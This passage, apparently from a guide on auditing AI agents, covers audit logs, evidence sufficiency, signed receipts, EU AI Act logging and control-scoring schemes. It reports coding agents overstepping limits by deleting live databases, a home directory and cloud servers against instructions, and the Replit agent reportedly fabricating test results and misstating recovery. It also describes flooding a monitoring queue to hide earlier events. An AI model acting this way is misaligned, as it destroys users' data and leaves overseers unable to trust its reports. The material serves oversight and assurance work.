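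Joshi and colleagues' prototype has almost the opposite strengths. Each entry includes a hash of the policy rules in force, so an investigator can tell which version produced a decision. However, nothing in their log would reveal later changes to its entries.

### How records get lost

Microsoft's toolkit writes audit entries directly to storage and separately sends events to outside systems, such as security monitoring tools. These events wait in a queue that holds 1,024 by default. A background process normally sends them in batches of up to 100, at least every two seconds.

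Suppose the monitoring system stops responding and the toolkit waits for it, by default for up to ten seconds. During that wait, a busy gateway that serves many agents produces 1,500 new events. If the queue was empty, the first 1,024 fit. Each later event pushes out the oldest one, so the queue drops 1,500 − 1,024 = 476 events. The toolkit has to count the dropped events, so the company can find out how many it lost, but not what they were.

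Because the queue drops the oldest events, the monitoring system would miss the start of the burst. If the burst was part of an attack, the lost events might have shown how it began. An attacker could also send hundreds of harmless requests to push an earlier event out of the queue. Microsoft lists the limited queue as a defence against floods of events, but it mainly protects the computer's memory.

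The refund agent alone is unlikely to cause this problem. It makes about 340 calls a day, so at one event per call it would take three days to fill the queue.

Microsoft's *ADR-0019*, another design note, explains why the designers chose to drop events. Waiting for a slow monitoring system before each decision would slow down every agent, and letting the queue grow without limit could use up the toolkit's memory. The designers accepted some losses because they treat the audit log, not the event stream, as "the source of truth".

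This is reasonable as long as the company keeps a separate audit log. If the monitoring system holds the only copy, the 476 events are lost. The toolkit also includes an adapter for connecting an audit store to the queue, and an audit store connected this way can lose events too.

Longer outages cause losses in another way. After five failed attempts in a row, the toolkit stops sending events to the failed system for 60 seconds and then tries again. Microsoft's *ADR-0020* says this makes the queue less likely to overflow, because the background process no longer wastes time on a system that isn't responding. But the failed system may never receive the events it missed, because the specification allows retries but doesn't require them.

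The audit log can have gaps too. Under the specification, the toolkit can't authorise an action without recording it, but a storage failure also must not interrupt the program that requested the entry. If the disk is full, the toolkit might allow a refund without saving a record of it. The retailer could instead block refunds whenever it can't store an entry, while still letting the agent read tickets. Customers would wait longer for their money during an outage, but the retailer wouldn't make payments it couldn't trace.

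### Permitted, carried out and effective

Dana's approval shows that the retailer permitted the $350 refund, but not that the payment service carried it out or that the customer received the money. The payment service might reject the approved call because the order is too old, or it might accept the call but fail to deliver the money because the customer's card account has closed.

Microsoft's limitations page says that the toolkit's audit log records what an agent attempted and whether policy allowed it, but doesn't verify whether the action succeeded in the outside world. Microsoft's post for developers is less precise, and lists "execution outcome" among the things the log records. The longer audit entry has an outcome field, but it defaults to "success", so unless someone changes the value, the entry will show a success even if no one checked.

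Suppose the gateway sends a $350 refund and the connection fails before the payment service replies, so the gateway has no record of whether the payment went through. If it logs a failure and tries again, the customer could receive $700, and if it logs a success and moves on, the customer could receive nothing. The accurate entry is "unknown", an option that Microsoft was planning to add.

The retailer can resolve the uncertainty by looking up the refund in the payment service's records. If the gateway gave the refund a unique reference before sending the request, the payment service can use that reference to recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice. Its records can also show whether the bank later returned the money.

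## When a record counts as evidence

The gateway's log entry for Dana's approval is good evidence that a person approved the $350 refund, but not that staff approved the month's other large refunds. Whether a record counts as evidence depends on the claim. A useful test is whether the record would probably look different if the claim were false.

### Testing the approval claim

Suppose the example retailer claims that a person approved every refund above $200 last month. Its written policy isn't evidence for this claim, because the policy would read the same even if the gateway hadn't enforced it. An unbroken hash chain isn't evidence either, because the chain would stay intact if a refund had never been logged. The 240 denied calls show that the gateway blocks some requests, but they don't show whether a person approved the refunds that were paid.

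The 60 escalated calls come closer to being evidence. If one entry gives a refund's amount and a later one names the person who approved it, together they support the claim for that refund. But the gateway would have recorded the same 60 escalations if another 20 large refunds had bypassed it.

The 10,000 allowed calls could disprove the claim if the entries include amounts. Most of these calls probably only read tickets or look up customers, but a single $300 refund among them would mean the gateway had let a large refund straight through.

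The best evidence starts with the payment service's list of refunds. The assessor looks for an approval in the gateway's log that matches each refund above $200. The list includes any refunds the script made, so the assessor can find a large payment that no employee saw. If the retailer claims only that a person approved every large refund that went through the gateway, the gateway's log might be enough. The risk is that a company tests only this claim but reports that a person approved every large refund, including those that didn't go through the gateway.

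Even a genuine approval doesn't show that the approver had the relevant facts. *Does Your ‘Agent Governance’ End Up Governing Everything But The Agent Itself?*, an article from the research firm Forrester, describes a hypothetical agent that asks a manager to approve a supplier. The agent mentions the supplier's low price and fast delivery but leaves out a pending lawsuit and a failed quality audit. The manager reasonably says yes, and the log correctly records an approval. Similarly, Dana might have refused the $350 refund if the agent had told her that the customer had claimed for three other damaged coats that month. To show that she made an informed decision, the retailer would have to save what she saw.

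### Existence, design and operation

Auditors ask whether a control exists, whether its design suits its purpose, and whether it operated throughout a period. Answering each question requires a different kind of record.

The gateway's installed copy of policy version 12 is evidence of existence for the approval rule. It shows that the rule was in place when someone made the copy, but not that the rule is good.

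A test report can be evidence of design. Suppose an engineer sends a $201 refund to a test copy of the gateway, which holds it, and then five $180 refunds for the same customer, which the gateway allows. The engineer then sends a $300 refund directly to a test version of the payment service, so the gateway never receives it. The report shows that the control can stop a single large refund, but that its design doesn't ensure that a person approves all large payments.

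To show that the control operated all month, the retailer needs a comparison of the payment service's list with the gateway's approvals for the whole month. Dana's approval shows only that the control worked once. If someone had switched the rule off for a week and then restored it, a copy of the policy from the last day of the month would still show the rule switched on, but the comparison could show refunds without approvals.

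*AgentStripes* (2026), a maturity model from a team at the company Algen.AI, makes a similar distinction. It gives each released agent between 0 and 7 stripes and records the strength of the evidence separately, on a scale from documentation to independent testing. The team applied it to 30 public agent projects using only their code and documentation. No release could get more than two stripes without evidence from actual runs.

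The team also had language models repeat the ratings. When the models judged the same evidence again, 27 of the 30 levels stayed the same. When the team changed which evidence it showed them, only 11 of 22 stayed the same. The team revised its rules after seeing the first results and hasn't yet validated the levels, but the contrast suggests that the choice of evidence can affect a rating more than repeating the judgment does.

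### The Decision Evidence Maturity Model

A company can keep extensive logs and still be unable to answer an auditor's questions. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Evidence Maturity Model for Agentic AI*, uses the term "container fallacy" for the mistake of assuming that the logs will be enough. The containers are things that hold evidence, such as audit trails, signed permissions and logs from tool firewalls. Solozobov surveyed seven kinds and argues that an auditor can use each to answer one question well, but not a closely related one. A firewall log, for example, shows that an agent had permission to send a command to a database, but not what the command did there. If the command deleted the data, a reader could easily mistake the log for evidence of the deletion.

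Solozobov's model, published in May 2026, replaces the question "is there a log?" with a relation between three things:

S ⊆ Q × P × 2<sup>E</sup>

Q is the set of questions that an outsider is entitled to ask about a decision. P is the set of properties of the decision, such as who authorised it. E is the set of evidence sources, and 2<sup>E</sup> is the set of all their combinations. A question, a property and a combination of sources together belong to S if those sources are enough to establish that property for that question.

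Suppose an auditor asks whether someone with the right authority approved the $350 refund. The gateway's log names Dana but doesn't show that she was allowed to approve refunds, so the log alone isn't enough. The log plus a dated list of authorised staff would be. If the auditor asks only which rule caused the gateway to hold the refund, the log is enough. The notation makes the question explicit, but someone still has to judge how much evidence is enough.

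The model has eight properties. For each one, it gives one of five verdicts:

- **Fully fillable:** the records establish the property.
- **Partially fillable:** the records establish some of it.
- **Structurally unfillable:** the available records can't establish it, for example because nobody saved the information.
- **Opaque:** the property depends on the language model's internal reasoning.
- **Conflicting:** the sources disagree.

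Solozobov asks what information the agent had, which rules constrained it and which actions were open to it, rather than trying to reconstruct the model's reasoning. This is sensible for an audit because a model's explanation of its choice may be wrong, but an assessor can check whether the choice was within the agent's limits.

The table applies the properties to the $350 refund, using only the four log entries for the request, policy check, approval and execution. The questions are plain-English readings of Solozobov's terms, and the last two follow how his software measures those properties.

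| Property | Question | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor identity | Who requested the refund? | The refund agent's name | Fully fillable |
| Principal authority | Who had authority to approve it? | Dana's name, but not her authority | Partially fillable |
| Action boundary | What could the agent do at the time? | No list of its tools and permissions that day | Structurally unfillable |
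| Policy basis | Which rule applied? | The rule and the policy version | Fully fillable |
| Decision basis | Why did the agent request $350? | No access to the model's reasoning | Opaque |
| Data and resource touch | What did the agent read and act on? | The order and amount, but not the ticket or customer record | Partially fillable |
| Lifecycle context | What was the situation afterwards? | The payment service's acceptance, but not whether the money arrived | Partially fillable |
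| Verification strength | What action did the agent carry out? | The call and the payment reference | Fully fillable |

Solozobov's software combines the first two properties into one, which leaves seven. It then calculates a completeness score by averaging the points for each property: 1 if it is fully fillable or opaque, 0.5 by default if it is partially fillable, and 0 if it is structurally unfillable. The refund's combined identity property is partially fillable, so the refund scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 1 × 0) / 7, or about 64%.

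This score can be misleading. The refund gets a full point for reasoning that nobody can read, and without that point it would score 50%. If the retailer saved a copy of the agent's tools and permissions, the score would rise to about 79%, but an auditor still wouldn't know whether Dana had authority to approve refunds. Solozobov acknowledges that a strong property can hide a missing one in the score, so his software also reports the verdict on each property.

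The model's five levels describe how readily a company can produce evidence:

1. **Ad hoc:** staff gather records by hand after someone asks, which takes days or weeks.
2. **Process-attested:** the company has documented its controls, but staff still need hours or days to reconstruct a decision.
3. **Property-instrumented:** the system records the required properties by design, and software reconstructs a decision in minutes or hours.
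4. **Sufficiency-tested:** the company tests whether its records can answer a set of specific questions.
5. **Continuously attested:** the company monitors whether its records remain sufficient and raises an alarm if they don't.

A company can have a different level for each property. Its overall level is the lowest among the properties that the auditor's questions require. The retailer might be at level 3 for policy basis, but if staff have to search old emails to find out who could approve refunds, it is at level 1 for the question about Dana.

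### Scenarios and incidents

Solozobov tested the software on 140 synthetic scenarios. Twenty described conventional systems with no agent, and the other 120 covered three arrangements of agents, each working either within one platform or across several. The table shows the average completeness scores.

| Arrangement | Within one platform | Across platforms |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with tools | 85.0% | 71.1% |
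| Several agents working together | 67.5% | 53.6% |
| Agent with human approval | 94.3% | 79.3% |
| Conventional system | 100% | Not tested |

The pattern is plausible because human approval identifies someone who took responsibility, while a chain of agents can obscure who authorised an action, and records often don't carry over between platforms. But Solozobov wrote both the scenario generator and the scoring rules, and built his expectations about these problems into them. He says the ranking therefore agrees with his hypothesis "by construction".

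He also applied the model to public accounts of three incidents in which coding agents destroyed data:

- In July 2025, an agent on the software platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin's company. It held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). Lemkin had told the agent not to proceed without human approval.
- In August 2025, a user of the coding tool Cursor reported that its assistant had run a command to delete his or her entire home directory. The only source is the user's forum post, *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, which says that the computer's built-in protections blocked some of the deletions.
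- In February 2026, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code deleted the servers and database of an online course platform, using Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud infrastructure.

All three incidents scored 57.1%. The public accounts established who acted and what the agent did, and partly established what information it had and what happened afterwards. They didn't establish which policy applied or what the agent had permission to do. The scores match because all three incidents received the same verdicts, with partial information counted as 0.5 by default. Each incident would have scored 43% if partial information had counted for nothing and 71% if it had counted in full.

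An account by the course platform's owner, Alexey Grigorev, weakens one of these verdicts. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev writes that he had moved to a new computer without the file Terraform uses to track existing infrastructure, so Terraform created duplicates. While Claude Code was deleting them, Grigorev gave it an archive containing the old file, which described the real platform. Claude Code loaded this file and then ran Terraform's "destroy" command.

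Grigorev writes that he let the agent run Terraform commands instead of reviewing them himself, and that this one sounded logical, so he didn't stop it. This is at least partial evidence of what the agent had permission to do. Solozobov, who cites the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1424* for the case, rates that property as structurally unfillable, meaning only that his software couldn't fill it from the records he used. An incident's score may therefore depend on how widely the assessor searched.

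Solozobov developed the model alone, and his paper is a preprint. He presents the exercise as a feasibility test, not as validation. It shows that the software can apply his rules repeatedly, but no independent assessor checked whether its verdicts were right. None of the cases produced a conflicting verdict, and he didn't test records that an attacker had altered. The software also did poorly at finding where one decision ended and the next began when several agents worked within one platform, scoring 0.13 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

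The list of properties is still useful because the retailer could use it to discover, before a dispute, that nobody keeps a dated list of who can approve refunds.

### Who produced the record

A record is weaker evidence if the person or system that produced it had reason to misstate the facts or could easily get them wrong. The agent's own account is usually the weakest. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152*, the Replit agent reportedly fabricated test results and wrongly claimed that the database couldn't be restored, which delayed the recovery.

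Software around the model can keep a better record. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) proposes that the program that runs an agent's tools sign a receipt for each call. The model can't access the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt. If its output reports a refund and no receipt exists, the company knows the report is false. But whoever runs the program can access the key and could forge a receipt.

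Gupta's *Verifiability-First Agents* (2025) also proposes signed receipts, which a separate system checks against the agent's explanations. The paper claims that agents then can't do anything undetected, because every valid tool call has to pass through the layer that signs the receipts. That holds only if there is no other route to the tools, and the retailer's script shows how easily a company can leave one open.

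The retailer operates the agent and also produces the gateway's log, so the log is the retailer's account of its own conduct. An employee who wants to hide an unapproved refund might be able to edit the log, and a manager facing an audit might prefer not to look for missing entries. The payment service has less reason to hide the retailer's mistakes. After the Terraform deletion, for instance, Grigorev couldn't tell whether his backups still existed. Amazon, whose cloud service had received the command, confirmed that the command had deleted the database and every backup visible to him. Amazon later restored the data from a copy that only its staff could find.

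Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, proposes making such outside records systematic. He argues that a record should be impossible for the agent or its operator to forge, and that the agent's owner should be able to verify it independently. It should come from a separate party that was present, stay confidential, and remain available if the agent fails. His proposed system, Sello, works as follows:

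1. The agent presents a digital token when it calls a service. The token proves its authority and contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the token and handles the call. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and hashes of the input and output.
3. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with its own key and publishes it in a public log.
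4. The owner uses the token to find the receipts, checks the signatures and decrypts them.

If the payment service used Sello, the retailer would get a coat refund receipt that its own employees couldn't forge. The receipt would contain a hash of the request but wouldn't state the $350 amount, so the retailer would also need the original request to confirm it. If the script used the same token as the agent, its 2,500 calls would produce receipts too.

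Figuera compares Sello with other receipt systems and finds that in most of them the agent or its operator signs the receipt. In Signet, the closest alternative, the tool's server also signs. Figuera is promoting Sello, his own design, but who holds the signing key is a good question to ask of any such product.

Sello has serious limits, which Figuera acknowledges. An action that doesn't involve an outside service produces no receipt, and a service could collude with the operator. The largest obstacle may be that services have no incentive to issue receipts. Until they issue them, an assessor can download the payment service's list of transactions directly instead of accepting a copy from the retailer.

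Independence also doesn't make a record relevant. The payment service can confirm that it paid $350, but not that Dana approved the refund. The assessor needs the service's list to find the large refunds and the retailer's own records to find the approvals. The retailer could strengthen those records by having Dana sign each approval with a key that only she controls. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) addresses this problem by reporting whether a receipt is intact separately from whether its contents support the claim. It also warns that receipts can retain sensitive information, so companies need to limit what they store and who can read it.

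### Agents from outside suppliers

Suppose the retailer had bought its refund agent from a supplier that ran the agent on its own servers. As Forrester points out, a company in this position may receive only a description of what the agent can do and claims about how it behaves. It may have no access to the instructions, tests or plans needed to check those claims. The supplier could provide logs, but it would choose what to include and would have a commercial interest in appearing reliable.

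The retailer could ask for a report from an independent auditor who has inspected the supplier's controls. The report would be useful evidence of how the controls were designed, and of how they operated if the auditor tested them over a period. But it would usually describe the service as a whole, so it probably wouldn't show what happened to the $350 refund. Signed receipts from the payment service would be evidence of part of what happened, because the supplier couldn't write them.

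Forrester suggests that companies could also give less access to agents that don't disclose their plans for review. A plan only states what the agent intends to do, so the company would still need to compare it with the agent's actions. The retailer's most practical option is to route every payment request through its own gateway and keep the payment key there. It could then collect good evidence about refunds even if the agent's reasoning remained hidden.

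### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, which include some uses of AI in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. A shop's refund agent probably isn't high-risk, but an agent that decides whether customers can get credit might be.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it after its release. The article lists required log fields only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must include at least the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result.

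Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers, the organisations that develop these systems or have them developed, to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Organisations that use the systems have the same minimum under Article 26(6), according to BAUER GROUP's compliance documentation, *Record-Keeping*. The 90-day default in Microsoft's toolkit would be too short.

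Providers must keep a system's documentation much longer, for ten years, as the software company Flux Point Studios notes in its guide to the Act. Years later, an investigator might therefore find good evidence of how a company designed a control but no logs showing whether it worked.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The new dates are:

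- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment and credit assessment.
- **2 August 2028** for AI in products covered by the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices and machinery.

The Omnibus clarifies the scope of the grace period for some systems already on the market, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

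A company could keep its logs for the full six months and still lack evidence that its human oversight worked. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because the logs don't show how people delegated work or exercised oversight. This is the paper's interpretation, not a regulator's ruling. If a credit-assessment agent asked Dana to approve a loan, its log might show her name and the time, but not whether she had seen the applicant's unpaid debts.

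## Combining findings into an assessment

A manager deciding whether to keep the refund agent running needs a verdict on the whole agent, but evidence usually supports findings on one control at a time. The assessor has to combine those findings, and different rules for combining them can produce different verdicts from the same evidence.

### From a claim to a finding

The assessor starts with a claim the retailer's managers are willing to defend, such as "the refund agent pays only the refunds our policy allows". This is too broad to test directly, so the assessor lists what could make it false and which control should prevent or limit each failure. A customer might talk the agent into a large refund, which the approval rule should stop. Someone might misuse the payment key, and least privilege should limit the damage.

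Next, the assessor chooses a test for each control and decides what counts as a pass before running the test. An assessor who sets the pass mark after finding three unapproved refunds may be tempted to accept three. Each test produces a finding of pass, fail or unknown.

Suppose the assessor reaches the findings below for the invented refund agent. The weights, also invented, reflect how much harm the assessor thinks a failure could cause.

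| Control | Test | Finding | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership recorded | The inventory names a current employee as the owner | Pass | 1 |
| Least privilege | The agent's credentials permit only what its task requires | Fail | 4 |
| Refund approval | Every refund above $200 that the agent issued has an approval | Pass | 3 |
| Logging enabled | The gateway logs the agent's calls | Pass | 1 |
| Email restricted | The agent can email only the customer who opened the ticket | Unknown | 1 |

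Least privilege fails because the payment key also permits payouts to any account. Whether the email control works is unknown because nobody has tried to make the agent send email to another address.

These findings describe only the agent, but the system also includes the gateway, the payment service and the script that shares the key. The approval control passes for the agent, but its result for the system is unknown because nobody has checked the script's 2,500 calls for large refunds. The assessor therefore can't reach a verdict on a system by averaging the findings for its parts.

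Averages are even less informative for a whole organisation. If the refund agent scored 50% and the retailer's nine other agents scored 100%, the average would be 95%, and a director who saw only that number wouldn't know that one key could empty the payment account.

### Four rules for the same findings

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Count the passes | 3 of 5 | 60% |
| Leave out unknowns | 3 of 4 | 75% |
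| Add up the weights | (1 + 3 + 1) of 10 | 50% |
| Fail the agent if any control fails | Least privilege failed | Fail |

A simple count works for controls of roughly equal importance, such as whether each of 50 agents has a named owner. For the refund agent, it gives a missing name the same weight as a dangerous key. If someone tested the email control and it passed, the score would rise to 80% even though the key still permitted payouts to strangers.

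A score that leaves out unknowns fairly describes the tested controls. But when it is used as a target, it rewards leaving controls untested. If the assessor had never tested least privilege, the agent would have passed three controls out of three and scored 100%.

Weights help the retailer decide what to repair first. Fixing the key would add 40 points, while a successful email test would add only 10. But much of the 50% score is the assessor's opinion, even though it looks like a measurement.

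The strictest rule suits a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an agent may go live. But it doesn't show how serious a failure is, since an agent with no recorded owner fails just as an agent whose key grants too much access does. If most of a company's agents fail, the rule doesn't help decide which to fix first. The retailer could apply the rule only to failures it would never accept, such as a payment key that grants too much access, and use weights for the rest.

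### The Trustworthy AI Posture framework

Lupo and colleagues propose a way to automate the whole process, from a legal requirement to a verdict. They studied how companies currently demonstrate that they use AI responsibly and found that existing models covered only parts of the work. Their own model, the Trustworthy AI Posture framework (TAIP), follows this path:

Regulation → claim → risk and policy → control → evidence → audit → feedback to managers

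Managers turn a regulation into a claim, and risk staff work out what could make the claim false. Engineers run controls, which produce evidence. Auditors test the evidence against the claim and report to the managers. If a control fails, anyone can trace it back to the claim it undermines.

The framework packages this work into "AI Assurance Objects", software units that take in a claim and evidence and produce a verdict. The smallest building block contains an objective, the risks to it, a test for each risk, and an expected success rate, which expresses how much failure the company will tolerate. For example, a company might require its controls to successfully handle 98% of a model's fabricated answers.

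The calculation method stays the same when the requirements change, so a company could replace an Australian checklist with a European one without rebuilding the software. Lupo and colleagues also want companies to be able to start an assurance object alongside each agent, even one that runs for only a few seconds.

#### The posture tree

The objects form a tree. The claim is at the root, the objectives and risks are on the branches, and the tests are the leaves. The software works upwards from the leaves:

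1. For each test, it divides the number of successful checks by the total number of checks.
2. For each point above the tests, it calculates a weighted average of the scores below, s = Σ w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>, with weights that add up to 1.
3. It compares each score with the threshold for that point and records a pass or a fail.
4. At the root, it compares the score with limits that senior managers or a regulator have set, and reports green, amber or red.

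In the paper's simplest example, a company checks every day whether a model's performance has drifted. Over 20 days, the success rate is 90%. That is below the 95% threshold for the risk of undetected drift, but the top-level claim needs only 90%, so it is green.

This happens because the software sends the scores up the tree. Elsewhere, Lupo and colleagues describe sending up each point's pass-or-fail result instead. Their longer example shows that the two methods can give opposite verdicts.

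#### The Copilot case

The longer example concerns FairOrg, a fictitious professional services firm with 2,000 staff. It is testing Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work, together with an agent called PolicyHelper. FairOrg's board claims that the two "maintain data protection and adversarial resistance throughout their lifecycle". The Lupo team splits this claim into two branches with seven tests:

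| Branch | Test | Score | Weight in branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data (60% of the claim) | Files have sensitivity labels | 78% | 0.35 |
| | Rules stop Copilot from summarising sensitive files | 85% | 0.35 |
| | The log captures Copilot interactions | 95% | 0.20 |
| | Controls keep company data out of unapproved AI services | 90% | 0.10 |
| User interaction (40% of the claim) | The agent resists simulated prompt injection | 70% | 0.50 |
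| | Runtime protection blocks abusive prompts | 80% | 0.30 |
| | Users need multifactor authentication and an approved device | 90% | 0.20 |

The calculation is:

- Data: 0.35 × 78 + 0.35 × 85 + 0.20 × 95 + 0.10 × 90 ≈ 85%
- User interaction: 0.50 × 70 + 0.30 × 80 + 0.20 × 90 = 77%
- Whole claim: 0.60 × 85.05 + 0.40 × 77 ≈ 81.8%

Each branch needs 80% to pass, so data protection passes and user interaction fails. The claim also needs 80%, so it passes, and the verdict is "Green with Exceptions". Under the exception, FairOrg must strengthen PolicyHelper against prompt injection.

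If the software had passed the branches' verdicts upward instead of their scores, the claim would have received 60% for the data branch and nothing for the other, leaving it well below the threshold.

The board claimed both data protection and resistance to attack. The branch that tests resistance failed, so the claim as worded is false by FairOrg's own standard. An average lets a good result on one part make up for a bad result on another, which is the wrong rule for a claim that requires both. With perfect data controls, the average would have kept the claim green even if 84% of the simulated attacks had succeeded.

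The Copilot score of 81.8% isn't the probability or the amount of anything, because it adds the share of files with labels to the share of attacks that fail, and these have no common unit. Lupo and colleagues compare their method to a supermarket bill, which reduces many different items to one total, but the items on a bill can be added because their prices are all in the same currency.

The score also looks more precise than it is. The simulated attacker succeeded in three of ten attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%, which would put the score for the whole claim between 75% and 86%. FairOrg doesn't have enough evidence to know whether the score is above or below the 80% threshold.

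The authors acknowledge that averaging can hide failures, so their method checks every point in the tree separately and records each exception. These records protect readers who see them, but a summary of several hundred agents could easily show only the colour.

#### The benchmark

To show that companies need TAIP, the Lupo team screened 19,069 records from the academic literature and found 13 existing frameworks for auditing or assuring AI systems. They rated each framework from 0 to 5 in three areas: governance (how it defines claims and thresholds), operations (how it collects evidence), and audit (how it turns evidence into a verdict). At level 1, a framework relies on documents; at level 3, software can read the evidence; and at level 4, the framework supports continuous assessment.

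The ratings rest on 22 yes-or-no questions. A framework gets no credit for telling companies to keep a risk register unless it supplies a template or format for one. Strength in one area can't make up for weakness in another, so a framework can't reach level 4 in audit without level 4 in the other two. Here are some of the results:

| Framework | Governance | Operations | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
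| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| CapAI, a procedure for checking conformity with the EU AI Act | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| SMACTR, a five-stage internal audit | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Hybrid-DLT, a proposal for logging on a blockchain | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| TAIP | 4 | 4 | 4 |

None of the 13 reached level 4 in all three areas, and only Hybrid-DLT reached it in any. The paper then rated TAIP 4 in each area on the same scale.

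This rating is weak evidence that TAIP works. The scale comes from the TAIP paper itself, and level 4 requires features that are central to TAIP, including reusable profiles of claims and thresholds and a formula for combining evidence. The paper acknowledges that the scale could favour TAIP and says that the scale's strict rules reduce this risk, but strict rules can't correct for a scale that measures the wrong things. NIST never meant its framework to calculate a verdict, so the framework's 0 for audit mostly reflects a different purpose.

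TAIP's score of 4 for operations is also generous. The framework requires each evidence record to contain a time and a success or failure, with optional details, but it doesn't supply the software to collect those records from a company's tools.

The benchmark is more useful as a list of what an assessment might be missing. A retailer with excellent logs but no thresholds has the same problem as Hybrid-DLT, and one with a detailed policy but no evidence linked to it resembles NIST's framework.

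### The toolkit's compliance grade

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, the software that could run the retailer's gateway, gives a letter grade instead. According to Microsoft's *Tutorial 18 — Compliance Verification & Attestation*, the toolkit calculates a percentage with the formula

coverage = floor(passed / total × 100)

and converts it into a letter:

| Coverage | Grade |
|---|---|
| 90% or more | A |
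| 80–89% | B |
| 70–79% | C |
| 60–69% | D |
| Below 60% | F |

"Floor" means rounding down, so a company that passed 26 of 29 controls (89.7%) would score 89% and get a B. By default there are ten controls, one for each risk on a list from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security. All ten count equally, so a company can lack any one of them and still score 90% and get an A.

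If the retailer applied this scale to its own five findings, the refund agent would get a D by simple count, a C with unknowns left out, and an F with the findings weighted. But the toolkit tests something else, so it would probably give the agent an A.

In basic mode, the toolkit checks whether Python can import the software component for each control. For insufficient logging, the control passes if Python can import AuditChain, even if no agent has ever written to the log. For unauthorised escalation, the toolkit looks for EscalationPolicy, and this check would pass even if nobody had written the $200 rule.

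An A in basic mode therefore means that at least nine of the ten components are installed. A developer could get an A on a new laptop with no agents. This is a reasonable test for a broken installation, but Microsoft presents it as much more. The tutorial's introduction describes the package as a way to prove compliance, and one example checks for "all data protection controls" under European privacy law by looking for three components. Another example blocks deployment for a D or an F and labels an A "clear for deployment", so the retailer's agent would go live with its overpowered key.

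Evidence mode is more demanding. It also reads a manifest, a file in which a running deployment lists:

- the policy files it has loaded;
- whether those policies deny any actions, or deny everything they don't explicitly allow;
- the tools it has registered;
- where it sends audit entries;
- the state of its identities;
- the versions of its software packages.

An optional strict setting fails the check if this evidence is missing or weak. An A with a sound manifest means that the components are installed and that a real deployment has reported loading policies and setting up a log. For the refund agent, the manifest could list policy version 12 and the four tools.

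The manifest still wouldn't show that the policy is any good. A policy's only deny rule could forbid a harmless action, and the list of loaded files doesn't show that the gateway would allow five $180 refunds. The payment key's rights are set at the payment service and the script doesn't use the toolkit, so the manifest wouldn't expose either problem. The deployment also writes its own manifest, so the manifest is weaker evidence than a test by someone else.

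A company can also replace the ten controls with its own list. That could make the grade more relevant, but two companies with an A may then have passed entirely different checks.

### Scores for severity and exposure

The toolkit's grade weights every missing control equally. Severity scores try to measure how serious a weakness is. The most widely used, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), rates software flaws from 0 to 10. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) combines a CVSS score with a second score, AARS, for risks specific to agents.

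Huang, Lambros and colleagues (2025), in *AAGATE*, describe a platform that uses AIVSS to decide how to respond to an agent's behaviour. Several of them also work on OWASP projects. The platform watches an agent's calls and scores any suspicious event. It then follows a decision tree based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a method from Carnegie Mellon University that recommends an action instead of producing a number. The paper gives two examples:

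| Event | CVSS | AARS | AIVSS | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A high-risk agent misuses a tool | 9.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | Isolate the agent, cancel its access and declare an urgent incident |
| Something looks wrong in the software supply chain | 9.3 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Track the problem, patch it and notify the owner |

The decision tree makes the score useful, because an engineer needs to know whether to shut the agent down and can't tell from a score of 8.7 alone.

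The second example is worrying because a low score for agent-specific risk roughly halves a severity of 9.3. This happens because both AIVSS scores equal 0.97 times the average of the two inputs. But a critical flaw in a software library is no less dangerous when it has nothing to do with agents. If attackers could use it to take over the retailer's gateway, they could approve their own refunds. Adding the agent-specific risk to the severity, or taking the higher of the two scores, would avoid this problem. Huang and colleagues offer the two cases as illustrations and don't test whether the scores lead to good responses.

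#### Scoring an asset

AIVSS scores one weakness or event. Engelberg, Goldberg and colleagues (2026), in *AI Native Asset Intelligence*, score a whole asset, such as a server, an account or a database. They work for Sola Security, a company that sells security software. Their base score is the highest of three numbers:

B = max(B<sub>mis</sub>, B<sub>vec</sub>, B<sub>min</sub>)

The first, B<sub>mis</sub>, measures bad settings:

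B<sub>mis</sub> = c × (1 − ∏(1 − w<sub>i</sub>))

Each bad setting has a weight w<sub>i</sub> between 0 and 1, and c is the cap on the score. If the retailer's payment account has two bad settings with weights of 0.6 and 0.3, and the cap is 0.75, its score is 0.75 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.7) = 0.54. More bad settings would raise the score by smaller and smaller amounts, but never above 0.75. The cap stops a long list of minor faults from pushing an unimportant test server to the top of the ranking.

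The second, B<sub>vec</sub>, depends on the number of attack paths, p, that lead to the asset:

B<sub>vec</sub> = 1 − e<sup>−p/τ</sup>

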